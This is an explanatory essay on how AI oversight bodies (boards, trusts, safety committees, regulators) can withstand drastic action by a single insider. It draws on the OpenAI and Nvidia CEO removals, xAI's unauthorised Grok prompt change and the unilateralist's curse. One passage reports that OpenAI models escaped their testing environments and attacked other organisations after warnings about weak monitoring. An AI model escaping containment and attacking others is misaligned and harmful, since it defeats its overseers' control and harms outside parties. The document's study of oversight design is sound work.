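# Designing AI oversight institutions that withstand one insider's drastic action

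## What is an AI oversight institution, and how can one insider upset it?

An AI oversight institution is a body with formal power to check the people who build or run advanced artificial intelligence. Company boards are the oldest kind. Some AI companies have added trusts and safety committees, and governments have begun to write AI laws for regulators to enforce. Most of these bodies act by agreement, after their members meet, argue and vote.

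An insider is someone whose position gives them authority, access or information that outsiders lack. One insider can sometimes act before the others agree by taking a drastic action, meaning a step that has large, hard-to-reverse effects and is taken outside the usual process or without colleagues' consent. For example, an engineer can rewrite a live chatbot's instructions overnight, or a director can gather just enough votes to dismiss a chief executive. Several insiders who act together form a faction, which counts as one actor because three people who settled their votes beforehand contribute only one judgement between them.

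### Boards, trusts, committees and regulators

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are incorporated in Delaware. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it described the usual chain of command. Shareholders elect and can remove the directors. The board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, whose team hires and manages everyone else. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board runs the company's business or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board determine how officers such as the chief executive get and keep their posts. A board can therefore normally dismiss a chief executive by an ordinary vote, without asking the shareholders.

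A few directors can decide an ordinary vote. By default, a majority of the directors must attend for a meeting to count (a quorum), and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can meet and three can decide. Bylaws can lower the quorum to one-third, which lets two directors decide at a meeting of three. Companies can also set higher numbers. A board may hand most of its powers to a committee of just one director, though the committee cannot change the bylaws. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing, so one dissenter can force the others to meet but cannot stop them from acting once they do.

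Only shareholders can dismiss a director, according to Mondaq's account of *Kurtz v. Holbrook*. In that 2010 case, Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a board. So a board that fires its chief executive cannot use the same vote to remove that person as a director. Directors who think a colleague is reckless have to outvote the colleague or persuade the shareholders to act.

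A trust puts another group of overseers above the board. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and they influence it by electing a majority of its directors rather than by running it themselves. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes two further powers in the original design: advance notice of certain major board actions and a broad right to request information.

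Safety committees have a narrower job. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety changes and halt a model's release. By late November 2026, Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the AI industry runs on, had formed a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia says the committee consists only of independent directors, who are not part of the company's management.

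Regulators work from outside, through companies' legal duties to publish, report or submit to inspection, and they depend heavily on what companies tell them. In September 2026, a private watchdog group, the Midas Project, raised the alarm after OpenAI had released its latest models, arguing that the company might have broken California's AI safety law. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for those releases.

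### Company purpose and share classes

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors ultimately serve the financial interests of shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance those interests with the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and with a public purpose named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

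The duty leaves directors wide discretion. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, though in a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less. Members of the public who fear harm from the company's models cannot sue on this ground.

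A court first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, which arose from a financing deal that would take the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. When the directors of an ordinary company sell control, they must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must still balance all three interests, and dismissed the claims against them. The dispute was about money, not safety, but the reasoning matters for AI companies. A board that informs itself first has strong legal protection if it gives up revenue to halt a risky release, and much the same protection if it weighs the risk and releases the model. Because the legal form widens what directors may do without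 requiring either choice, the decision rests with whoever holds the votes.

Who holds the votes depends on the company's share classes. An ordinary share carries both a claim on profits and a vote. Dual-class stock separates the two, so outside investors can buy into the company while a few people, typically its founders, keep most of the voting power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. So did 41% of all new listings, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

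Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October ahead of a planned stock-market listing, provides for five classes.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders, among others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
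| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Under this plan, someone who buys up Class A shares gains a claim on the profits but almost no control. This is a strong defence against a hostile bidder, but it also means that no ordinary shareholder majority can overrule a few trustees or founders who err together. Two provisions reduce this risk. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A holders. Morley and colleagues explain that, in the trust's original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

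### Four kinds of drastic action

An insider can start something, stop something, remove someone or disclose something. These actions differ a good deal in who can undo them and how fast.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI changed the standing instructions of Grok, its live chatbot. Grok then kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa with users of Musk's social network, as Newsday reported. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could review future changes. The company had already reversed the change when it issued the statement late on 15 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A company can usually restore or withdraw a system on its own servers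 within hours or days. But if an insider publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies.

Stopping is easier to undo. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company made that decision, but where a release needs one official's signature, that official could also block it by refusing to sign. Whoever ordered a halt, or the body above them, can lift it the same day, but they cannot recover the lost time. The delay may matter little for a new product and a great deal for a system that was defending a hospital's network.

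A removal takes longer to repair because it involves people's trust as well as their votes. *Jensen Huang's fate hangs on Nvidia's board after overnight meeting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board met on the night of 11 November 2026 to consider removing Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. He formally resigned the next day, according to *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO* (Mills, 2026). Eleven days later, on 23 November, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him. Sam Altman returned to OpenAI even sooner after its board dismissed him in November 2023. A board can reappoint a chief executive by ordinary vote, but it cannot cancel a shareholder vote that removed a director.

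Nobody can reverse a disclosure once people have read it, although a company can dismiss or sue the person who leaked it and a court can sometimes delay publication. For example, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes internal e-mails, seen by its reporters, in which two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about weak monitoring of new models.

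### Three kinds of insider and two kinds of error

Some insiders who act alone mean well but are wrong. An engineer might misread a log, conclude that a model is copying itself to an outside server, and shut down a service that thousands of people are using.

Other insiders serve themselves or an adversary. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Ding had taken hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Sabotage cases can be less clear. In 2024, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company then sued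 in a Beijing court, alleging deliberate sabotage through altered code (Insurance Journal, 2024). ByteDance's allegations are not court findings.

Sometimes the lone insider is right and colleagues are wrong. The two OpenAI employees sent their e-mails months before the company's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The New York Times reported that executives had told them the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The escapes bear out the employees' worry, though they do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented them. The employees used the ordinary channel. If they had shut down the tests themselves, their colleagues would have had to judge that step without knowing how things would turn out.

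An institution cannot write a separate rule for each kind of person, because nobody knows at the moment of decision which kind is acting. A saboteur can claim a safety emergency, and someone who is sincerely mistaken can feel as certain as someone who is right. Requiring four signatures for any change to a company's live system hinders a saboteur, but it equally hinders an engineer who has correctly spotted a disaster at three in the morning. Each rule therefore needs to be tested against the saboteur, the person who is sincerely mistaken, and the person who is right.

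Wrongful action is doing something that ought not to happen, and wrongful blocking is preventing something that ought to happen. Either term makes sense only once the action is specified. If a committee member halts a safe and useful release, the error is wrongful action when the action in question is the halt, and wrongful blocking when it is the release. People comparing two rules can easily misunderstand each other if they don't specify which action they mean.

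A safeguard that reduces one kind of error can increase another. Suppose an AI company lets any engineer on duty shut down a live model, and engineers want to do so 100 times in a year. In 10 cases the model is doing harm, and in the other 90 the alarm is false. With no safeguard, the company has 90 wrongful shutdowns and blocks no rightful ones. Now suppose a second engineer must agree, and rejects 80% of the false alarms but also mistakenly rejects 20% of the real ones. Wrongful shutdowns fall from 90 to 18, but the number of rightful shutdowns blocked rises from zero to two.

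The company has avoided 72 needless outages but left two harmful models running. The safeguard is worthwhile only if leaving one harmful model running does less than 36 times as much harm as one needless outage. Even this comparison slightly overstates the safeguard's value, because the other eight justified shutdowns now have to wait until the second engineer answers the phone. The rule stops a hostile engineer from causing an outage alone, but it also lets a hostile second engineer keep a harmful model running by refusing to approve the shutdown.

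Planners of nuclear forces face the same trade-off. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) describe what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma: nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. A state that puts more weight on "always" may have to accept a greater risk of unauthorised use.

### Authority and ability

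"Authority is not the same thing as ability," Lewis and Tertrais write. Laws or rules give a person authority, which may differ from what that person can actually do. An American president has the legal authority to order a nuclear strike, but the officers with the keys and codes have to carry it out. A two-person rule divides that ability between two authorised people so that neither can complete a step alone, which makes a single officer less likely to launch a weapon without an order.

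The xAI employee had the ability to make the change but not the authority. Company policy forbade it, but the employee could get around the review that should have caught it. Directors usually have authority but lack ability. Together they can order a halt to a training run, but they are unlikely to have the passwords, so the order takes effect only if staff obey it. Ability can also depend on political support. A board may have enough votes to dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal may not last if employees and investors refuse to accept a successor. Holders of Anthropic's Class A shares will have the right to vote on many matters, but they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", according to the company filing that Lichtenberg quotes.

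A safeguard that works well against one insider may therefore do nothing to stop another. A higher voting threshold divides authority, which restrains a faction on the board but not an engineer with access to the live system. Two-person access controls restrain the engineer, but not a board majority that gives lawful orders to willing staff. Disclosure is the hardest action to prevent by either method, because someone who already knows a secret can reveal it without a vote or access to the system.

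## What happened when boards removed the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia?

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Three years later, Nvidia's directors accepted Jensen Huang's resignation and said they did not intend to take him back. Altman returned after four days and Huang after eleven. Both boards had the legal authority to act, but neither had enough support to make its decision last.

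OpenAI's directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and the people involved still disagree about how far that complaint concerned AI safety. Nvidia does not offer a second case, because its board is not known to have removed Huang, who has led the company since co-founding it in 1993.

### OpenAI, 17 to 22 November 2023

In 2023 a Delaware non-profit controlled OpenAI. A company beneath it raised money from investors, who accepted a cap on their returns. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News soon after the crisis pointed out that the investors had no seat on the non-profit's board, although a planned share sale valued the business at $86 billion. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the board's chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the AI researcher Helen Toner,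 and the robotics entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call that he had lost his job and his board seat. They had kept Brockman out of their discussions. They then removed him from the board too but asked him to stay at the company, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, heard the news minutes before the public. The directors announced that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

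The four directors were the smallest possible majority of the six-member board, and they needed nobody else's consent. The usual rule that only shareholders can dismiss a director did not apply, because OpenAI's non-profit had no shareholders. Press accounts at the time described bylaws from January 2016 that let a majority of directors remove any other director, with or without cause. The bylaws also let a majority act by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice.

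On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in communication, not over malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that night Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

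Nadella's offer gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go. On Monday 20 November they published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter appeared, and more than 700 by the end of the day. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

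The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman. The planned share sale would have let them turn their OpenAI shares into cash, and his dismissal derailed it. An article in LegalTech News found it understandable that staff would oppose anything that threatened the sale. The signatures were therefore good evidence that the company would fall apart without Altman, but much weaker evidence that the directors had misjudged him.

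The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Sutskever left the company that May, and Murati left in September.

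### What the review and later testimony added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the reviewers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

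According to the summary, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The reviewers also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The directors had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company.

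Toner gave a different account on the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She defended the secrecy, saying the directors believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything. Taylor responded by pointing to the review's findings.

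These accounts conflict less than they appear to. If a chief executive misdescribes safety checks to the board, the directors lose trust in that person and can't tell what checks are actually in place. One observer could reasonably call this a problem of trust and another a problem of safety. OpenAI's summary is too short to show how much each concern influenced the four directors.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company over its turn towards profit. Questioned by Musk's lawyers, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them as a disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak. Most of the screenshots in the memo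 came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

Given this testimony, the four directors' votes did not amount to four independent investigations. Much of what they agreed on came from one memo, and much of that memo came from one executive, Murati. If her material was misleading, it could have misled all four. The outside directors did not depend on the memo entirely, though, because they also had their own dealings with Altman.

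Sutskever also described how badly the directors had misjudged the staff. He had not expected employees to cheer, or to feel strongly either way. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. By his account, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the merger did not happen.

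### Would a higher threshold have stopped the dismissal?

The four directors who removed Altman made up exactly two-thirds of OpenAI's six-member board, so a rule requiring at least two-thirds would not have stopped them. A three-quarters rule would have required five votes, so they would also have needed Brockman's vote or Altman's own. If the rules had barred a chief executive from voting on their own dismissal and counted only the other five directors, four votes would have been enough.

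| Approval required | Votes needed if all six directors count | Votes needed if Altman does not count |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 4 | 3 |
| At least two-thirds | 4 | 4 |
| At least three-quarters | 5 | 4 |
| Everyone | 6 | 5 |

A three-quarters rule would have blocked Altman's dismissal only if his seat counted towards the total. If his seat were excluded, the four directors who voted to remove him would have held 80% of the votes.

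Empty seats mattered as much as the voting rule in Altman's removal from OpenAI. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year, so four directors were enough for a majority. Sutskever testified that he had waited for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, and the departures helped create one. If the bylaws had required a majority of all nine seats, filled or not, the four would have been one vote short.

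Blocking the dismissal would not have restored calm. By Toner's account, Altman had already tried to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. If the four directors had lost a vote to remove him, they would have kept overseeing a chief executive who knew they had tried, and he would have had good reason to seek friendlier directors. Whether it would have been wrong to block the dismissal also depends on whether the dismissal was justified, which the people involved still dispute.

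### How Delaware law treats a surprise attack on a director

The four directors did not warn two of their colleagues before acting. Delaware's courts have considered surprise board actions like this several times, and the leading example is *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (Court of Chancery, 2002). Joseph Adlerstein was the chief executive of SpectruMedix, a small instrument maker, and one of its three directors. He controlled a majority of the shareholder votes. The other two directors secretly arranged to sell new shares that would give an outside investor voting control. They presented the plan at a board meeting, approved it over his objection and dismissed him.

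The court set the share sale aside because the directors had kept the plan secret from Adlerstein. He already had the legal power to vote out one or both of them before the meeting, and they hid the plan so that he would not use it.

The Delaware Supreme Court narrowed this protection in 2014, in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development*. Eldon Klaassen was chief executive and majority shareholder of a software company. His fellow directors agreed privately to replace him and told him at a regular board meeting. The court held that directors need no advance notice of what a regular meeting will discuss. It also held that deceiving a director makes the board's decision voidable, meaning that it stands unless someone successfully challenges it, rather than void, meaning that it never has any legal effect. Someone who goes along with a voidable decision can lose the right to challenge it, and Klaassen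 lost because he had cooperated for months before suing.

These cases are also relevant to non-profit boards. An article in LegalTech News cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision under which courts measure the duties of non-profit directors by standards developed for business corporations. But Altman would have struggled to use *Adlerstein*, because there were no shareholder votes for him to control. A warning would have given him time to persuade a wavering director, which might well have saved his job, but he would have had no legal power to stop the vote.

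It is harder to say whether the board could legally act without Brockman. Delaware's courts have long treated a special board meeting as invalid if some directors received no notice of it. The four directors could have argued that the bylaws let them act by written consent without a meeting. But they would also have had to show that the non-profit had validly opted out of Delaware's default rule that such consent must be unanimous. Altman got his job back within days, so no court ruled on the question.

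The LegalTech News article raised wider doubts about the directors' conduct. Directors must inform themselves before deciding (the duty of care) and put the corporation's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). The article saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally, but it questioned whether the board had informed itself properly, given the haste, the treatment of Microsoft and the apparent disregard for the share sale. It also doubted that the law let directors serve "all of humanity" while wholly ignoring the interests of investors and employees.

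### Nvidia, 12 to 23 November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. The company gave no reason. Days earlier he had admitted to being unfaithful to his wife, and CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* linked his departure to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. China has rejected the espionage allegation. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair.

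Nvidia's shares fell sharply in early trading but recovered most of the loss by midday, when they were down about 4%. *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* (Patel, 2026) puts the early fall at up to 16%. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites figures of 14% from the Associated Press and 12% from NBC News.

The board explained Huang's departure five days later, on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call. Jones told investors that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after disclosing personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, and that the directors had unanimously accepted his resignation. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Huang had written that day that he "would be honored" to return. Jones replied that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as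 CEO" and refused to take questions about the resignation.

Nvidia's board formally dismissed nobody. But the directors had met the night before Huang resigned to consider removing him, and they then refused his offer to come back, so the effect was much the same as a dismissal.

The board seemed to be in a strong position that evening. Quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion had beaten Wall Street's estimates by about $7 billion. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia board chairman confirms to investors that Huang will not return*, which carried a Reuters report, the board had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles to find Huang's successor. The shares rose 4.5% after hours.

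Five days later, on Sunday 22 November, the directors voted unanimously to restore Huang to all three posts, according to a securities filing described in Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). The company announced the decision the next morning. Associated Press' *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) called the move a surprise and drew a comparison with Altman. Nvidia said that after several meetings with Huang the directors were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

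President Donald Trump was open about his part in this. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying he "convinced" the board. Asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, Trump said it probably had, but that the long term mattered more. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes administration officials strategising over a weekend and giving the company assurances.

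Some details rest on thinner evidence. Mollman, in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, repeats a report by the news site Semafor, based on one unnamed source, that Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, summarises reporting by The Information that the attorney general told Trump the Justice Department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang, and that Vice President JD Vance relayed this to the directors. Nobody has shown that, without the president, the board would have stood by its decision to remove Huang. Xinhua quotes a market strategist, Steve Sosnick, who thought it impossible to separate the government's influence from that of shareholders.

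Nvidia's shareholders made their view plain on Monday, when the share price was up about 34% at midday, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). Xinhua reported a gain of 31.5% for the day, Nvidia's largest since May 2003. *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) values the rise at about $1 trillion.

These figures also show how much pressure had built up beforehand. If a 31.5% rise was worth $1 trillion, Nvidia was worth about $3.2 trillion on the Friday before the vote. It had been worth about $3.8 trillion at Tuesday's close, before Jones ruled out Huang's return. The company had lost roughly a sixth of its value in three trading days, despite good results. Monday's jump suggests that Huang's absence accounted for much of the fall, but there were other possible causes. The Wall Street Journal had reported on the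 day of the call that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's disclosures, and investors were worried about returns on AI spending.

### Votes, explanations and support

Nvidia's board gave way even though it had acted unanimously, which is the most agreement any voting rule can require. A voting threshold determines whether a board can take a decision, but it has much less influence on whether the decision survives. At OpenAI, a higher threshold might have helped indirectly, because the four directors would have needed evidence strong enough to convince Brockman, and his backing might have persuaded some of the staff. But a three-quarters rule that merely prevented the dismissal would have left the board just as weak against a chief executive whom the employees preferred to the directors.

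The lack of explanation did more obvious damage. OpenAI's directors used one sentence to accuse Altman of dishonesty and never gave an example. According to LegalTech News, staff and investors assumed the worst while Altman and his associates told their own story on social media. Nvidia's directors waited five days to give a reason and then took no questions. Neither board gave a full account at the outset, so nobody knows whether one would have held off the revolt. A full account would have carried legal risks, particularly for Nvidia, which was facing several investigations.

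OpenAI also lacked a successor whom the staff would accept. Murati sided with Altman within two days, and Shear had no following in the company. Nvidia did better because Kress, its finance chief since 2013, took over the same day. *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance*, which Henriques (2026) wrote with two Yale colleagues before the reversal, argued that the company's strong results proved it did not need Huang. But the results covered a quarter that had ended before he left, so they provide little evidence of how the company would have fared without him. Patel, who represents union-backed pension funds, faults the board for letting one person become so important.

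The decisive weakness in both cases was the directors' lack of support outside the boardroom. OpenAI's directors depended on employees who could leave together and on Microsoft, which was ready to hire them. Nvidia's directors faced falling shares, a petition with more than 180,000 signatures, and a president whose administration regulates the company's exports. None of these outsiders had a vote on the board. The directors could have sounded out some of them beforehand, but each conversation would have raised the risk of a leak, so Toner had a real reason for secrecy. Still, the four directors needed surprise for perhaps an hour, and to keep it they gave up the chance to build the support they needed for the rest of the week.

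Henriques and colleagues also reject two popular remedies, ending dual-class shares and appointing an independent chair. Some critics had blamed dual-class shares for Nvidia's troubles, but Nvidia had a single class of shares, and it already had an independent lead director. Its governance was far more conventional than that of OpenAI's non-profit, where investors were absent and directors chose one another, yet both boards reversed themselves.

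These two cases show that a lawful board vote, even a unanimous one, does not always settle the matter. They cannot show how often boards fail when they remove a powerful chief executive. The two cases became famous because the reversals were so public, whereas many dismissals happen quietly, as LegalTech News notes. Both also involved celebrated founders during an investment boom. A board that removed a less popular leader, or halted a dangerous release without removing anyone, might meet far less resistance.

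The reversals may also have weakened the boards' power to act again. In *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, Kahl (2026) points out that the directors first ruled out Huang's return because of his conduct, then issued a second statement justifying it by his candour and by government assurances about security, without explaining why the conduct no longer mattered. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him. If its findings are damaging, Kahl doubts that the same directors could realistically dismiss a chief executive whom the president campaigned for and whose return added $1 trillion to the company's value.

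## Why do well-meaning people who can each act alone act too often?

The four directors who dismissed Altman needed one another's votes, but many drastic actions require no vote. The xAI employee who rewrote Grok's instructions in 2025 needed only access to the live system, and any colleague with the same access could have done it too. When several people can each take a step alone, it happens as soon as the most eager one acts, and that person is often the one who has most overestimated its benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

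One of their examples is the spread of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced them, but the country had almost none until 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He expected little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, even though everyone else had held back.

### Five people who can each act alone

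Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants the common good and that the action is worth the same whoever takes it. In their model, each person's estimate of that worth equals the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

Suppose any one of five safety committee members can order a live model shut down. Shutting it down today would be a mistake, with a value of −1 compared with zero for leaving it running. The members' errors in estimating the value of a shutdown follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is about as large as the harm.

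A member approves the shutdown only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9% of the time, so each member holds back with probability 0.841. All five hold back with probability 0.841^5, or 0.422, which leaves a 57.8% chance that at least one shuts the model down. In general, if N people can act and the true value V is negative, the chance of wrongful action is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F(−V) is the probability that one person's error is too small to make the action look worthwhile.

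The five people's estimates are too high as often as too low, and on average they are correct. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which averages about +0.16 for five people even though the true value is −1. Bostrom and colleagues call this the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about why large groups of reasonably competent people tend to be right. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, while its highest estimate moves further above it.

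The table shows the chance that at least one person takes an action worth −1.

| People who can act alone | Typical error 0.5 | Typical error 1 | Typical error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 40.4% | 66.9% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 57.8% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 82.2% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 36.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

Better judgement greatly reduces the risk. Halving the typical error cuts it from 57.8% to 10.9% for a group of five. But a large enough group can outweigh this improvement. The risk for 20 people with the smaller error is higher than the 29.2% risk for two people with the original error. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten groups campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, each of which judges a tricky proposal correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will back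 a harmful proposal.

### The winner's curse

Bostrom and colleagues took the idea from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder avoids it by asking what the field is probably worth if every rival has valued it less, and bidding lower. Unlike an overbid, whose loss falls on the bidder, a mistaken shutdown also harms the model's users and the company.

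People often fail to make this correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a 1994 laboratory experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers made offers to a better-informed seller. In one version, where careless buyers would offer too much, bids averaged 3.78, while standard theory predicts about 3.00. In a second, where careless buyers would offer too little, they averaged 0.74 against a prediction of about 1.00. In a third, where neither error was expected, they averaged 2.03, almost exactly the predicted 2.00. The buyers therefore went wrong when they had to work out what the seller's acceptance would reveal, and were not simply reckless.

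Experienced bidders may do better. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who found that companies' bidding in US federal auctions was impressively rational. Those companies could learn from many auctions, but few directors or engineers will ever take more than one drastic action.

### When any one person can block

Now suppose the committee is considering a good action, worth +1, that needs all five members' consent, so the outcome depends on the most pessimistic member. Each member has a 15.9% chance of wrongly rejecting it, which gives a 57.8% chance that at least one blocks it.

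Bostrom and colleagues count one member's power to block an action as part of the same curse, "with merely the sign reversed", and their remedy covers it too. Their examples include treaties that every signatory must ratify and vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, though they admit that many vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good. Most of their calculations concern actions that anyone can start, but the same arithmetic applies to actions that anyone can block.

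If any one committee member can halt a release, the model predicts too many halts, whether the halt counts as blocking the release or as an action in its own right. Letting any member stop a release may still be sensible if a needless halt does much less harm than a bad release, but the rule favors halting.

Economists had studied both errors decades earlier. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations that accept a project if either of two reviewers approves it with organisations that require both to approve. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, the organisation accepts 96% of the good projects and 36% of the bad. If it requires both, it accepts 64% of the good projects and 4% of the bad.

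The economists Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice between requiring one reviewer's approval and requiring both depends on the projects that divide the reviewers. If those projects are worth accepting on average, one approval should be enough. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), they judged that the conditions favouring one approval "appear to be more plausible", which suggests that acting alone is not always the greater danger. But they studied economic projects, whose losses are usually limited. The case for requiring both approvals is stronger when a bad action could do far more harm than a good one could do good.

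### Three ways to lift the curse

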